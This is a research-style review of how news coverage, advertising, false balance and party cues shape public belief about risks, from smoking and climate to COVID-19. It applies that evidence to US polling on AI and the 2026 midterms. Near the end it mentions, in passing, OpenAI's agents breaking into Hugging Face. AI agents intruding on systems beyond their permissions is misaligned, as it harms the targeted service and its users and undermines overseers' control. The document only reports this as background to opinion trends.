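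Polls come closest to testing the argument that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. In Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters who had to choose preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Everyone in such a poll hears the same question, so it cannot show whether the argument changes minds. A suitable experiment would give some people the China argument, give others a different argument against regulation, and compare their support for the same bill. It should also include a version of the China argument followed by a reply, which could propose a binding international agreement. In the Engagious groups, some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, but most of them supported such an agreement.

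### Who is speaking, and who pays them

In the energy experiment, Brodeur and colleagues attributed each message to either a scientist or a news outlet. They found that the source affected only one of many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. But neither source had an obvious stake in the message. Readers might well treat the same claim differently if they knew that a data-centre company or a foundation worried about extinction had paid for it.

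No experiment found so far from 2025 or 2026 tests whether disclosing who funded a message about AI risk changes how people respond to it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) offers an indirect comparison. In that study, 2,144 people discussed a mistaken belief of theirs with a chatbot. A warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28 per cent less persuasive. Disclosing funding might have a similar effect, but people are much less likely to identify with a donor than with a party.

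Party cues, where voters change their view of AI because of what their party's leaders say, are also largely untested. Toscano and Stone asked voters whether they would be more or less likely to support a candidate, and randomly varied the candidate's party and position on AI. Trump voters favoured Republicans who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, which shows that a position on AI can affect how people say they will vote. To test a party cue, an experimenter would instead describe the same bill to everyone and vary only which leaders supported it.

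Cues from party leaders might still influence views on AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that political ideology did not predict support for regulating AI, so many voters may not yet know their side's position. A registered trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, tests a related question. Participants think about their economic identity or another identity before dividing $100 between four organisations. The trial, which was due to run until November 2026, varies identity, not the position of party leaders.

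### The missing experiment

None of these studies has all the features needed to show whether false balance or undisclosed money distorts what people believe about AI risk. A suitable experiment would first show all participants the spread of expert opinion, using the three groups from the latest AI Impacts survey (below 10 per cent, 10 to 25, and 25 or above), and tell them how few researchers replied.

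Participants would then read one of three articles. The first would have no quotations. The second would quote one researcher from each end of the range. The third would quote those two researchers plus another from the lowest group and one from the middle group. All three should be the same length and have the same headline.

The experimenters would also vary what readers learn about funding. They should choose a sceptic with real industry funding and a worried researcher with real philanthropic funding, so that they don't have to invent a sponsor. The articles with quotations would disclose the sceptic's funding, the worried researcher's, both, or neither. Including the group that reads the article with no quotations, there would be nine groups.

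Several measures would matter:

- **Perceived consensus.** Participants should estimate what share of researchers falls into each of the three groups, and also say how far researchers agree in general. Koehler's readers were misled much more on the general question than on the numerical one. If two opposed quotations make people forget the middle group, estimates of its size should fall below the true 25 per cent.
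- **Worry.** Questions should cover present harms as well as catastrophe, and everyone should answer in the same format, to avoid the trouble that sliders and buttons caused AI Impacts.
- **Policy support.** People should judge a specific bill with its costs stated, and have a chance to act, for example by writing to a legislator.

The experimenters should ask these questions straight after the article and again about four weeks later. They should report how many people moved up and how many moved down, as well as the average change.

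The experiment would need roughly 1,600 people for each kind of article to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in belief of a tenth of a standard deviation, about the size of the effect in the climate experiments. With three kinds of article, 4,800 people would have to complete the second survey, so 9,600 would have to start if half drop out. Hoes and Gilardi and Battiston and colleagues each recruited more than that. The same sample would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.14 standard deviations from disclosing both researchers' funding instead of neither. Testing whether disclosure changes the effect of the quotations would take several times as many people.

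## What happens to beliefs outside the laboratory

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to read one newspaper for ten years, so they estimate the effect of real coverage in other ways. Some look for natural experiments, in which people's exposure to coverage happens to differ almost at random. Others follow coverage and opinion over time to see whether they move together. This can be done for a whole country for decades, but it leaves more room for other explanations. Natural experiments usually give better evidence of cause and effect, but researchers can only use the ones that arise.

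### Advertising and silence

An advertiser can influence the news without making any claim, if editors avoid a subject for fear of losing the advertiser's money. Okie's *Tobacco Ads Snuff Out Anti-smoking Articles* describes three possible cases from the mid-1980s. *Ladies' Home Journal* cut every reference to smoking from an article it had commissioned on women's health. *The New Republic* commissioned an article on how cigarette advertising affected the press and then decided not to print it, and *The Atlantic* chose not to pursue a similar proposal. The editors denied that advertising was the reason, and any of them may have been telling the truth, since editors drop articles for many reasons.

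*Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking* (Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin, 1992) examined 99 US magazines over 25 years. It estimated the chance that a magazine would publish an article on the risks of smoking in a given year, adjusting for other factors that might affect coverage.

| | No cigarette advertising | Cigarette advertising | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
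|---|---|---|---|
| All magazines | 11.9% | 8.3% | 0.73 (0.42 to 1.30) |
| Women's magazines | 11.7% | 5.0% | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.69) |

For magazines as a whole, this comparison is inconclusive because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The result for women's magazines is clearer but imprecise, and it depends a good deal on the adjustments, since the two percentages alone imply an odds ratio of about 0.40.

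Warner and colleagues got a firmer result when they looked at the share of a magazine's advertising revenue that came from cigarettes. A magazine with the average share, 6 per cent, was 38 per cent less likely to cover the risks of smoking in a given year than one with none (interval 18 to 55 per cent). Magazines that refused cigarette advertising may have cared more about health to begin with, and the adjustments might not fully account for this.

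The gap grows over time. Assuming each year is independent, a woman who read one magazine for ten years had a 71 per cent chance of seeing at least one article on the risks of smoking if the magazine carried no cigarette advertising, and a 40 per cent chance if it did.

News about smoking and health may have led some Americans to quit. From 1950 to the early 1980s, the rate at which American smokers quit rose and fell with the amount of such news, most closely among the middle-aged. However, an event such as the Surgeon General's 1964 report could have caused both the news and the decisions to quit.

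For climate change, researchers have to measure the tone of coverage as well as its amount. *Advertising and media capture* (Beattie, 2020), a study of the influence of advertisers such as car makers, measured tone without relying on coders' judgement. It compared the phrases newspapers used with those in the reports of the UN's climate panel and in a sceptical response by the Heartland Institute, a think tank. A newspaper that often uses Heartland's phrases counts as more sceptical. Such a measure could wrongly count an article as sceptical if it quotes a sceptic to rebut him.

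*Lobbying in Disguise*, by Carattini, Matter and Roesti, studied advertising by American companies with an interest in slowing climate action. Where these companies spent more, news outlets covered climate change less often and in a more sceptical tone. The influence could also run from coverage to advertising. Brulle (2020) examined five major oil companies from 1986 to 2015 and found that their advertising depended mostly on media and congressional attention to climate change. But if companies advertise more when climate is in the news, heavy advertising should coincide with more coverage, and Carattini and colleagues found less. Their result on tone is weaker evidence that advertising affects coverage, because companies may prefer to advertise in outlets that already share their views.

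### Fox News and COVID-19

Fox News viewers differ from other Americans in age, politics and much else, so simply comparing the two groups reveals little about the channel's influence. Simonov, Sacher and colleagues (2022), in *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News*, instead used channel numbers, which cable companies had assigned years earlier almost at random. According to ProMarket's *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (2020), the US has more than 2,000 cable systems, and a channel's audience shrinks steadily as its number rises. Two similar towns may therefore watch different amounts of Fox News only because the channel has a lower number in one of them.

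Simonov and colleagues combined viewing figures with location data from about 8 million mobile phones. In early 2020, when several Fox hosts were playing down the coronavirus, a 10 per cent increase in Fox viewing in a zip code reduced compliance with advice to stay at home by 0.76 percentage points. The results for CNN and MSNBC, which supported lockdowns, were inconclusive. In an earlier version of the paper, Simonov, Sacher and colleagues (2020) estimated the Fox effect at 1.3 points, so its size is less certain than its direction.

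In that earlier version, the effect was strongest in places that had voted most heavily for Democrats. It was also largest in late March and April, when the White House recommended social distancing but some Fox hosts still questioned it. These patterns suggest that viewers were not just following their party or president. But people in towns where Fox News had a low channel number may have watched more of it for years, so the team could not tell whether they were reacting to that spring's broadcasts or had gradually learned to distrust experts.

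In *Opinions as Facts*, Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022) better isolated the effect of the broadcasts by comparing two hosts on the same channel. Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity had the two most popular cable news programmes in the United States, and in 2019 they covered similar subjects in similar ways. Carlson began warning about COVID-19 in late January 2020. Hannity hardly mentioned it for most of February, then accused Democrats of exploiting it. He didn't take the threat as seriously as Carlson did until mid-March.

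Carlson did more than report expert opinion. He hosted a virologist who alleged that the virus was a Chinese bioweapon, and for much of February even Anthony Fauci, a leading government expert, suggested that the United States would probably contain it. The comparison is therefore good evidence about trusted hosts who disagree over a danger, but not about false balance.

In a survey of 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or over, Hannity's viewers said they had changed their behaviour about four days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's about three days earlier. Cautious people may have preferred Carlson, so Bursztyn and colleagues also used local viewing habits. More people watch Hannity in places where Fox is popular and many people have the television on during his hour.

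To exclude people who had deliberately chosen Hannity, the team measured the first habit only among households not watching Fox, and Fox's popularity only outside the two hosts' hours. They also controlled for each habit separately, so that only the combination could affect the result. The table shows how many more people died of COVID-19 where Hannity's audience was one standard deviation larger relative to Carlson's.

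| Date in 2020 | Simple comparison with controls | Comparison using viewing habits |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March | 4% more deaths | 26% more deaths |
| 11 April | 9% more deaths | 33% more deaths |

The gap between the columns is a reason to treat the larger figures cautiously, and the larger figure for 11 April is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Bursztyn and colleagues regard the simple comparison as a plausible lower limit. They also cite Ash and colleagues, who used channel numbers to study Fox News as a whole and could not distinguish its effect on deaths from zero.

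The timing of the effect is more convincing than its exact size. The difference between the two programmes peaked in mid-February and disappeared by mid-March. The difference in viewers' behaviour lagged this by about two weeks, the difference in cases by about a month, and the difference in deaths by another two weeks. A permanent difference between counties would not rise and fall on this schedule.

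Fox has argued in court that viewers should not take its opinion hosts' statements as fact, and MSNBC has made a similar argument. But viewers may have taken these hosts more literally than that. When Bursztyn and colleagues offered 1,000 viewers a reward for guessing a statistic and let them choose a clip to help, about 75 per cent of Fox viewers and 60 per cent of MSNBC viewers chose an opinion programme over a news programme. Raising the reward from $10 to $100 made no difference.

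### MMR vaccination

The British MMR scare affected behaviour for much longer. In England, the share of children who had received the vaccine by their second birthday fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to 80 per cent in 2003–04. It did not return to 90 per cent until about 2011, the year after *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper. Some of the children who had not received MMR were still protected, because their parents had paid for separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines.

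A local newspaper's coverage of the MMR vaccine provides a rough natural experiment. In 1997 and 1998 the *South Wales Evening Post* published a series of articles about parents who believed that the vaccine had harmed their children. Brendan Mason and Peter Donnelly (2000) found that uptake fell by about 14 per cent in the area where the paper circulated and by about 2 per cent in the rest of Wales. The whole country heard the national news, so the gap probably has a local cause. The articles may have discouraged parents from vaccinating, but the paper may also have taken up the story because parents nearby were already worried.

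Dan Anderberg, Arnaud Chevalier and Jonathan Wadsworth (2011) studied which parents changed their minds during the MMR vaccine scare. Parents with more education had been more likely to have their children vaccinated, but their uptake fell faster during the scare, until it was lower than that of less educated parents. Educated parents may follow health news more closely, which normally helps their children but in this case exposed them to a false alarm. They also became less likely to accept other childhood vaccines that were not in dispute, so doubt about one product can apparently spread to others.

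### Climate concern over time

Public concern about climate change can shift within a few years. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26 per cent in 2004 to 41 per cent in 2007, then fell to 28 per cent in 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource. Scientists largely agreed throughout, so a change in the science cannot explain the swing.

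Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of concern from 2002 to 2010. They checked whether concern rose and fell with extreme weather, scientific information, news coverage, campaigning, the economy and elite cues (signals from politicians and other leaders). Elite cues and the economy had the largest effects. News coverage also had an effect, but its volume depended largely on politicians' actions and the economy. Scientific information had very little effect, and extreme weather had none. Carmichael and Brulle (2017) extended the analysis to 2013 and again found that concern followed elite cues and the volume of coverage more closely than it followed scientific information.

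These results rest on few observations, since nine years contain only 36 quarters. When Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins added the previous quarter's level of concern to the calculation, none of the other factors remained statistically significant. They argue, citing statisticians, that this step can hide real effects when the causes change slowly. Their defence is reasonable, but the ranking of causes is still less certain than the summary suggests.

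Scientific information may still be useful. A steady supply of it could keep concern much higher than it would otherwise be, even if it doesn't explain any of the rises and falls.

### Organised denial and party cues

The best-known account of how Americans came to divide over climate change is that industry and conservative think tanks spread doubt, the press repeated it, and much of the public believed it. The economist Jesse Shapiro (2014) has modelled how this could happen even when journalists know the truth. In his model, special interests make false claims that sound plausible to voters. Voters may think a reporter who rejects those claims is biased, so she reports them to protect her reputation. Voters can therefore remain ignorant. As background, Shapiro describes a surge of activity by conservative think tanks after the UN climate panel's first report in 1990, much of it aimed at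 the media.

This account explains where many of the doubts came from and why they lasted, but it less easily explains why Republicans came to hold them more than Democrats did. Readers of both parties saw the falsely balanced newspaper articles of the 1990s. Leading newspapers had largely dropped that false balance by 2005, yet the gap between the parties kept growing.

Merkley and Stecula (2020) proposed another explanation in *Party Cues in the News*: Republicans turned against climate science partly because Democrats were promoting it. They tracked scepticism using nearly 200 polls, some from as far back as 1986, and used a computer to measure whose messages appeared in the news. Scepticism followed cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. They also ran a survey experiment with 3,000 Americans to test whether such cues could cause the change.

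In *Who's to Blame for Climate Denialism?*, an essay for The Breakthrough Institute, Merkley and Stecula argue that Republicans mostly heard warnings about the climate from politicians they already opposed. They see "relatively little evidence" that the misinformation campaign reached the public directly in a meaningful way.

Voters have some reason to follow party signals. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes these signals as a shortcut for people who cannot judge the science themselves, but one they may follow with little regard for accuracy. Party signals do not shape opinion on every subject, though. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who took in more political news were more sceptical about global warming but no more sceptical about evolution. Conservatives'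 doubts about evolution probably come more from religion than from politicians, so party leaders have less room to change them.

Polls and news counts cannot fully separate the two explanations. Democrats are likely to talk about climate most when Congress is considering a bill, and Brulle's study shows that oil companies also advertise more when Congress is paying attention. A rise in Republican scepticism at such a time could come from dislike of the Democrats, the industry's campaign, or Republican politicians.

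Organised denial may also have worked through those politicians. The sociologist Riley Dunlap, who has long studied denial, called the Republican Party "a key cog in the 'denial machine'" in Common Dreams' *The Real Solution To Climate Polarization* (2016). The article urged readers to vote for Democrats, so it is better evidence of his view than of how Republicans formed theirs. But if industry money helped to persuade Republican leaders, and voters followed them, a study of the news could detect the influence of party cues without revealing the campaign behind them. The money would have influenced public belief without first changing what people thought scientists believed, a shorter route than the four-link chain from money to opinion.

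Friends and neighbours may matter as well. In a statistical model that the econometrician Jan Magnus helped to build, social pressure shaped American opinion on climate change much more than the media did. When Republicans controlled all news in the model, belief in climate change rose slightly in Democratic counties. Although this result comes from a simulation, it fits the idea that people can react against a message because of who sends it.

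### Field and laboratory effects

Economists often compare persuasive messages by their persuasion rate. This is the share of people who change their behaviour or answer because of a message, out of those who received it and would not otherwise have changed. If 64 per cent of people already want a law and a message raises the figure to 70.7 per cent, it has persuaded 6.7 of the remaining 36, or about 19 per cent. These figures are for the pessimistic statement about automation in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues.

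| Message | What people did | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic statement about automation, in a survey | Said that politicians should intervene | 19% |
| Hannity compared with Carlson (Bursztyn and colleagues) | Had not changed their behaviour by 1 March | 24% |
| Fox News in spring 2020 (Simonov and colleagues, 2020 version) | Did not stay at home | 6–28% |
| Fox News in presidential elections (cited by Bursztyn and colleagues) | Changed their vote | 27–58% |

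On this measure, real broadcasts had effects about as large as, or larger than, those of a message in a survey. The comparison is rough. The Hannity figure comes from the survey of viewers, so some of it may reflect who chose to watch him. Going out during a pandemic can also be dangerous, while answering a survey carries no such risk. Battiston and colleagues detected no effect two months later, whereas Fox viewers could hear their hosts' arguments again the next evening.

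A high persuasion rate can still mean a small change in the whole population. Hannity had about 4.2 million viewers on an average night. Even if he persuaded 24 per cent of them, that would be about a million people, or 0.3 per cent of Americans. The MMR scare had a much larger national effect, lowering vaccine uptake by about 12 percentage points, probably because every kind of news outlet covered it for years.

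### When campaigns seem to work

In most of these cases, people could not easily check the danger for themselves. Cigarettes take decades to cause cancer, measles had become rare in Britain by the 1990s, and few Americans knew anyone with COVID-19 in February 2020. Even extreme weather, which people can see, did not measurably change American concern about the climate.

Campaigns also seem to work better before the public has formed firm opinions, and the most persuadable people may be those who follow the news but have not yet made up their minds on the issue. Educated British parents shifted most on the MMR vaccine, and conservatives who followed the news were the most sceptical about global warming.

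Scares and campaigns are also more likely to change beliefs when a party or outlet that people trust takes a side. Hannity's viewers had trusted him for years, and Republican voters could tell which side was theirs from who issued the warnings. This evidence is tentative because researchers tend to study scares and campaigns that visibly changed something. To establish what makes a campaign succeed, they would also need to study a fair number that failed.

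Catastrophic AI risk meets the first two conditions fairly well, since nobody has experienced such a catastrophe and many people have only recently heard of the debate. Whether it meets the third is less clear while voters remain unsure where their party stands. No natural experiment found so far tests whether coverage or advertising has changed beliefs about AI, but the 2026 data-centre campaign may offer one. Television markets often cross state borders, so if Build American AI bought local airtime to reach voters in Kansas, many people in western Missouri would have seen the same advertisements. Researchers could compare the beliefs of those viewers with those of Missourians just outside that market, before and after the campaign.

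## What the public thinks of AI and whether campaigns have moved it

The evidence on whether the AI campaigns changed American opinion comes mostly from polls and the November 2026 midterm elections. Polls reliably show trends only when the pollster repeats a question in the same words, because different wording may get a different answer even if nobody has changed their mind.

### Trends in repeated questions

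Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since, including in the latest survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026.

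Other pollsters have found more recent changes. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of 1,397 adults expected more harm, up from 44 per cent a year earlier.

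In a September poll of 1,277 adults, 39 per cent called AI's impact on society negative, the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

| Question | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
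| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| AI will mean fewer US jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64%, August 2024 | 71%, June 2026 |
| AI will reduce US jobs over 10 years (Gallup) | 73%, 2025 | 79%, 2026 |
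| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |

All three pollsters who asked about jobs found a clear rise in pessimism. Their results on general attitudes differ more, probably because they offer different answer options. Pew and Gallup include a middle option, which 37 per cent of Pew's respondents and 52 per cent of Gallup's chose in 2026. Quinnipiac does not, so people with mixed feelings have to pick a side or decline to answer. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, pessimism rose by 11 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 7 and the share expecting more good fell by 4, so many of the new pessimists may have been undecided before.

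The Reuters/Ipsos change is too small to mean much. If the August poll was about the same size as September's, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 3 points.

### The public and the experts

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than AI experts are. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 56 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Forty-seven per cent of the experts were more excited than concerned, compared with 11 per cent of the public.

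If the industry has tried to make Americans as optimistic about AI as its own experts are, it has not succeeded. But the gap does not show that the public has been misled. People who work on AI may benefit from it in ways that truck drivers will not, so both groups could be right about their own prospects. An expert can also expect AI to do a lot of good and still see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, as many AI Impacts respondents may have done. Pew compared each group's own outlook, so its figures do not measure perceived consensus.

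### Which dangers people worry about

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025 asked about several dangers separately. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that 77 per cent worried about AI being used to stir up political chaos, 71 per cent about too many people losing their jobs permanently, and 61 per cent about the electricity AI needs. Two thirds worried that people would give up human relationships for AI companions.

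Opposition to data centres is mostly about their local effects. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 65 per cent opposed having one in their community and 24 per cent supported it. Among opponents, 72 per cent gave electricity costs as a reason, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. The poll had no direct question about children, but the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64 per cent in a year.

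Fear of losing control of AI is harder to track. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found almost nothing on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks. Pollsters now ask about loss of control more often. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,051 adults in which most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use AI to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether.

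In an Associated Press-NORC poll shortly before the midterms, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Respondents could call both important, so the answers don't show which they would put first. They also don't show how many people fear extinction, since someone could want human control because of a biased hiring tool or an unsafe car.

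### Concern and votes

Voters can dislike AI without basing their vote on it. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports a survey of roughly 100,000 midterm voters. About 6 in 10 said AI would do more to hurt society than help it, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote. About 9 in 10 called the cost of living a crucial or major factor.

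Two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do more harm than good to society, NDTV Profit reported. The poll also asked voters to choose the country's most important issue from six options. According to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), 39 per cent chose the economy and 33 per cent chose the state of democracy. AI was not an option, so the results don't show how it would have ranked.

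Data centres seem to have mattered more to voters than AI in general. They were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most Republicans opposed having a new one in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A data centre may affect a voter's electricity bill, whereas many people think AI's wider dangers will mostly affect others. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70 per cent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30 per cent of employed people were concerned about their own jobs, up from 21 per cent the year before.

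### Party differences

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2023, 59 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 46 per cent of Democrats. By June 2025, the share had fallen to 50 per cent among Republicans and risen to 51 per cent among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025).

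Democrats may since have become more concerned about AI than Republicans. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 49 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans were very concerned. Including those who were somewhat concerned narrowed the gap, to 89 and 78 per cent. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. CBS, however, found in September that views did not closely follow party. The questions differed, so these results cannot show that the gap is widening. That would require new party figures from Pew for the question it repeats.

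Americans disagree less about whether the government should do more about AI. About two thirds think it has done too little, with almost no difference between the parties, according to a survey described in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. But *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal since 2024. A Republican president had replaced a Democratic one since then, so the reversal probably reflects opinions of Donald Trump more than opinions of AI.

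Few people in the Associated Press-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI, so party leaders could still influence their supporters' views, as they did on climate change. Trump has opposed slowing AI down, yet about half of Republicans think it is moving too fast.

### The midterms as a test

Leading the Future, a campaign network that wants light federal regulation, backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them (85 per cent) won in November. NDTV Profit noted that two of the races were still undecided. Public First, a network that wants stricter rules, backed 17 candidates, and 10 (59 per cent) won. These results are very weak evidence of whether either network persuaded anyone.

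Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. As an invented example, suppose 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95 per cent chance of winning without its help and the other eight had a 40 per cent chance. About 41 would then be expected to win even if its money had no effect. If Public First's 17 candidates had an average chance of 59 per cent without its help, about 10 would be expected to win. Public First's lower success rate could therefore mean only that it chose harder races.

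The election was also a poor test because so many voters were judging the president. CBS News (2026) called it a referendum on Trump, and voters unhappy with the economy favoured Democrats. According to a tally cited in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026), most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. This suggests that their party mattered more than which side of the AI debate funded them.

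Leading the Future's largest defeat came in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. NDTV Profit reported that it spent more than $4.1 million there, while Stan reported $4.8 million. Graham lost the heavily Republican state to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews clearly thought the data center issue would help her, but the national swing to the Democrats would have helped her too, and one race is not enough evidence to separate the two effects.

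Leading the Future may have helped to defeat Alex Bores in the New York primary in June, but his defeat is no evidence that the group turned voters against AI regulation. Democrats in the district chose another supporter of regulation, Micah Lasher, whom the group had not targeted. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

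Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin is an interested party, but Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, had also observed months earlier that Bores was far from the lead when the attacks began. Both the attacks and the larger sum that Public First spent promoting him brought him attention. Either could explain his rise, as could ordinary campaigning.

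Direct votes on data centres are better evidence of what people think. Stan reports that voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so national opinion is surely less lopsided. But industry arguments about jobs and tax revenue apparently won over few of these communities.

A better study would first estimate the share of the vote each candidate could expect before the money arrived, using the district's past votes, early polls and the national swing. It would then compare how far funded and unfunded candidates beat or missed their estimates. Suppose that results typically differ from such estimates by 4 percentage points. With 48 funded candidates and a large comparison group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting an average effect of about 1.6 points. With only 17 funded candidates,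 the effect would have to be about 2.7 points for them to have the same chance, and many close races are decided by less than that.

Even this comparison would measure votes rather than opinions about AI, and many of the advertisements never mentioned AI. To measure persuasion, a network could run its advertisements in a randomly chosen subset of similar towns, and an independent pollster could ask people in all the towns about AI policy before and after. The campaigns have the money for this, but they may not want to publish the results.

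### Why concern has risen

Concern in Pew's surveys jumped between December 2022 and August 2023. That was two years before Leading the Future existed, three years before the security incidents of summer 2026, and also before the recent disputes over data centres, so none of these can explain the increase. The remaining explanations are the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022, the news coverage that followed, and the warnings from AI laboratory leaders in May 2023.

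Direct experience of chatbots probably did not cause most of this early rise. Only 18 per cent of Americans had used ChatGPT in 2023, Gottfried and colleagues report, and young adults were the most likely users in later surveys. Yet concern rose slightly more among older people, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Age | December 2022 | August 2023 | June 2026 |
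|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% |

*Share more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life.*

Most people must have formed their impressions from the news or other people. Pew did not ask its question between December 2022 and the end of July 2023, so nobody can tell from its figures whether opinion shifted before or after the warnings in May.

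Concern about AI has been stable nationally since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. A cause that affected everyone in much the same way, such as national news about AI risk, cannot easily explain these opposite changes. Worry about jobs is a more likely reason for young people's pessimism. Gallup found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent in one year.

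Young adults also use chatbots heavily, so direct experience could have made some of them more negative about AI. But 30 per cent of Americans say chatbots help their productivity, compared with 5 per cent who say they hurt it. Finding a chatbot useful at work may itself make people worry that it will replace them. A panel study could test for these effects by following people from before they began using AI and comparing them with people who never started.

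The increases in the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls are harder to explain because several things happened at once. Quinnipiac finished its second poll in March 2026, so the 11-point rise it found cannot be due to the summer's security incidents. Disputes over data centres had spread by then and may have contributed. In the CBS exit poll, people who thought AI would do more harm than good also tended to oppose a local data centre, but they might have disliked AI first and opposed data centres because of it. Comparing how opinion changed near proposed sites and elsewhere would help to show which came first.

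Leading the Future was also active during this period, but its message was favourable to AI and opinion moved the other way. Its advertising may still have had an effect, because concern might have risen even more without it. Most of the advertising probably came later. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that AI super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-July, a little over half of the $79 million that Stan gives for the whole campaign. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million in the bank at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

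A backlash against the spending is also a poor explanation for the national trend, because Weigel was already describing populist anger about AI in both parties in November 2025, when the networks had barely begun to spend. Resentment of the spending may have reinforced that anger later, particularly in places such as Bores's district where voters saw a lot of advertisements.

So far there is little sign that the 2026 security incidents made many more Americans worried. The rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll from August to September came as the public was learning more about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and as laboratory leaders were calling for a slowdown. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they had followed news of those calls. The rise could be due to chance, and even if it was real, the incidents, the warnings or both could have caused it.

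Another comparison also suggests that opinion changed little. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In the Associated Press-NORC poll just before the midterms, after the incidents and the warnings, 64 per cent thought it was developing too fast. The questions and answer options differed, so the comparison could miss a modest change. The incidents may also have changed which dangers people found believable, as they seemed to in the Engagious groups, without making many more people worried.

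The effect of the amount of news coverage is hard to separate from the effect of the events themselves. Most people learned about the Hugging Face break-in and the laboratory leaders' warnings through the news, so coverage and concern would probably have risen together in either case. To separate the two effects, researchers would need frequent polls and counts of stories on each subject. They would also have to allow for journalists covering AI more because their audiences had become interested in it.

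### Influencing legislators without persuading voters

A campaign can fail to change public opinion and still get the laws it wants or block those it opposes. Legislators can more easily ignore voters on an issue that few voters treat as decisive. A candidate who knows that two thirds of voters distrust AI, but that only a quarter consider it crucial, may worry more about several million dollars of hostile advertising on another issue.

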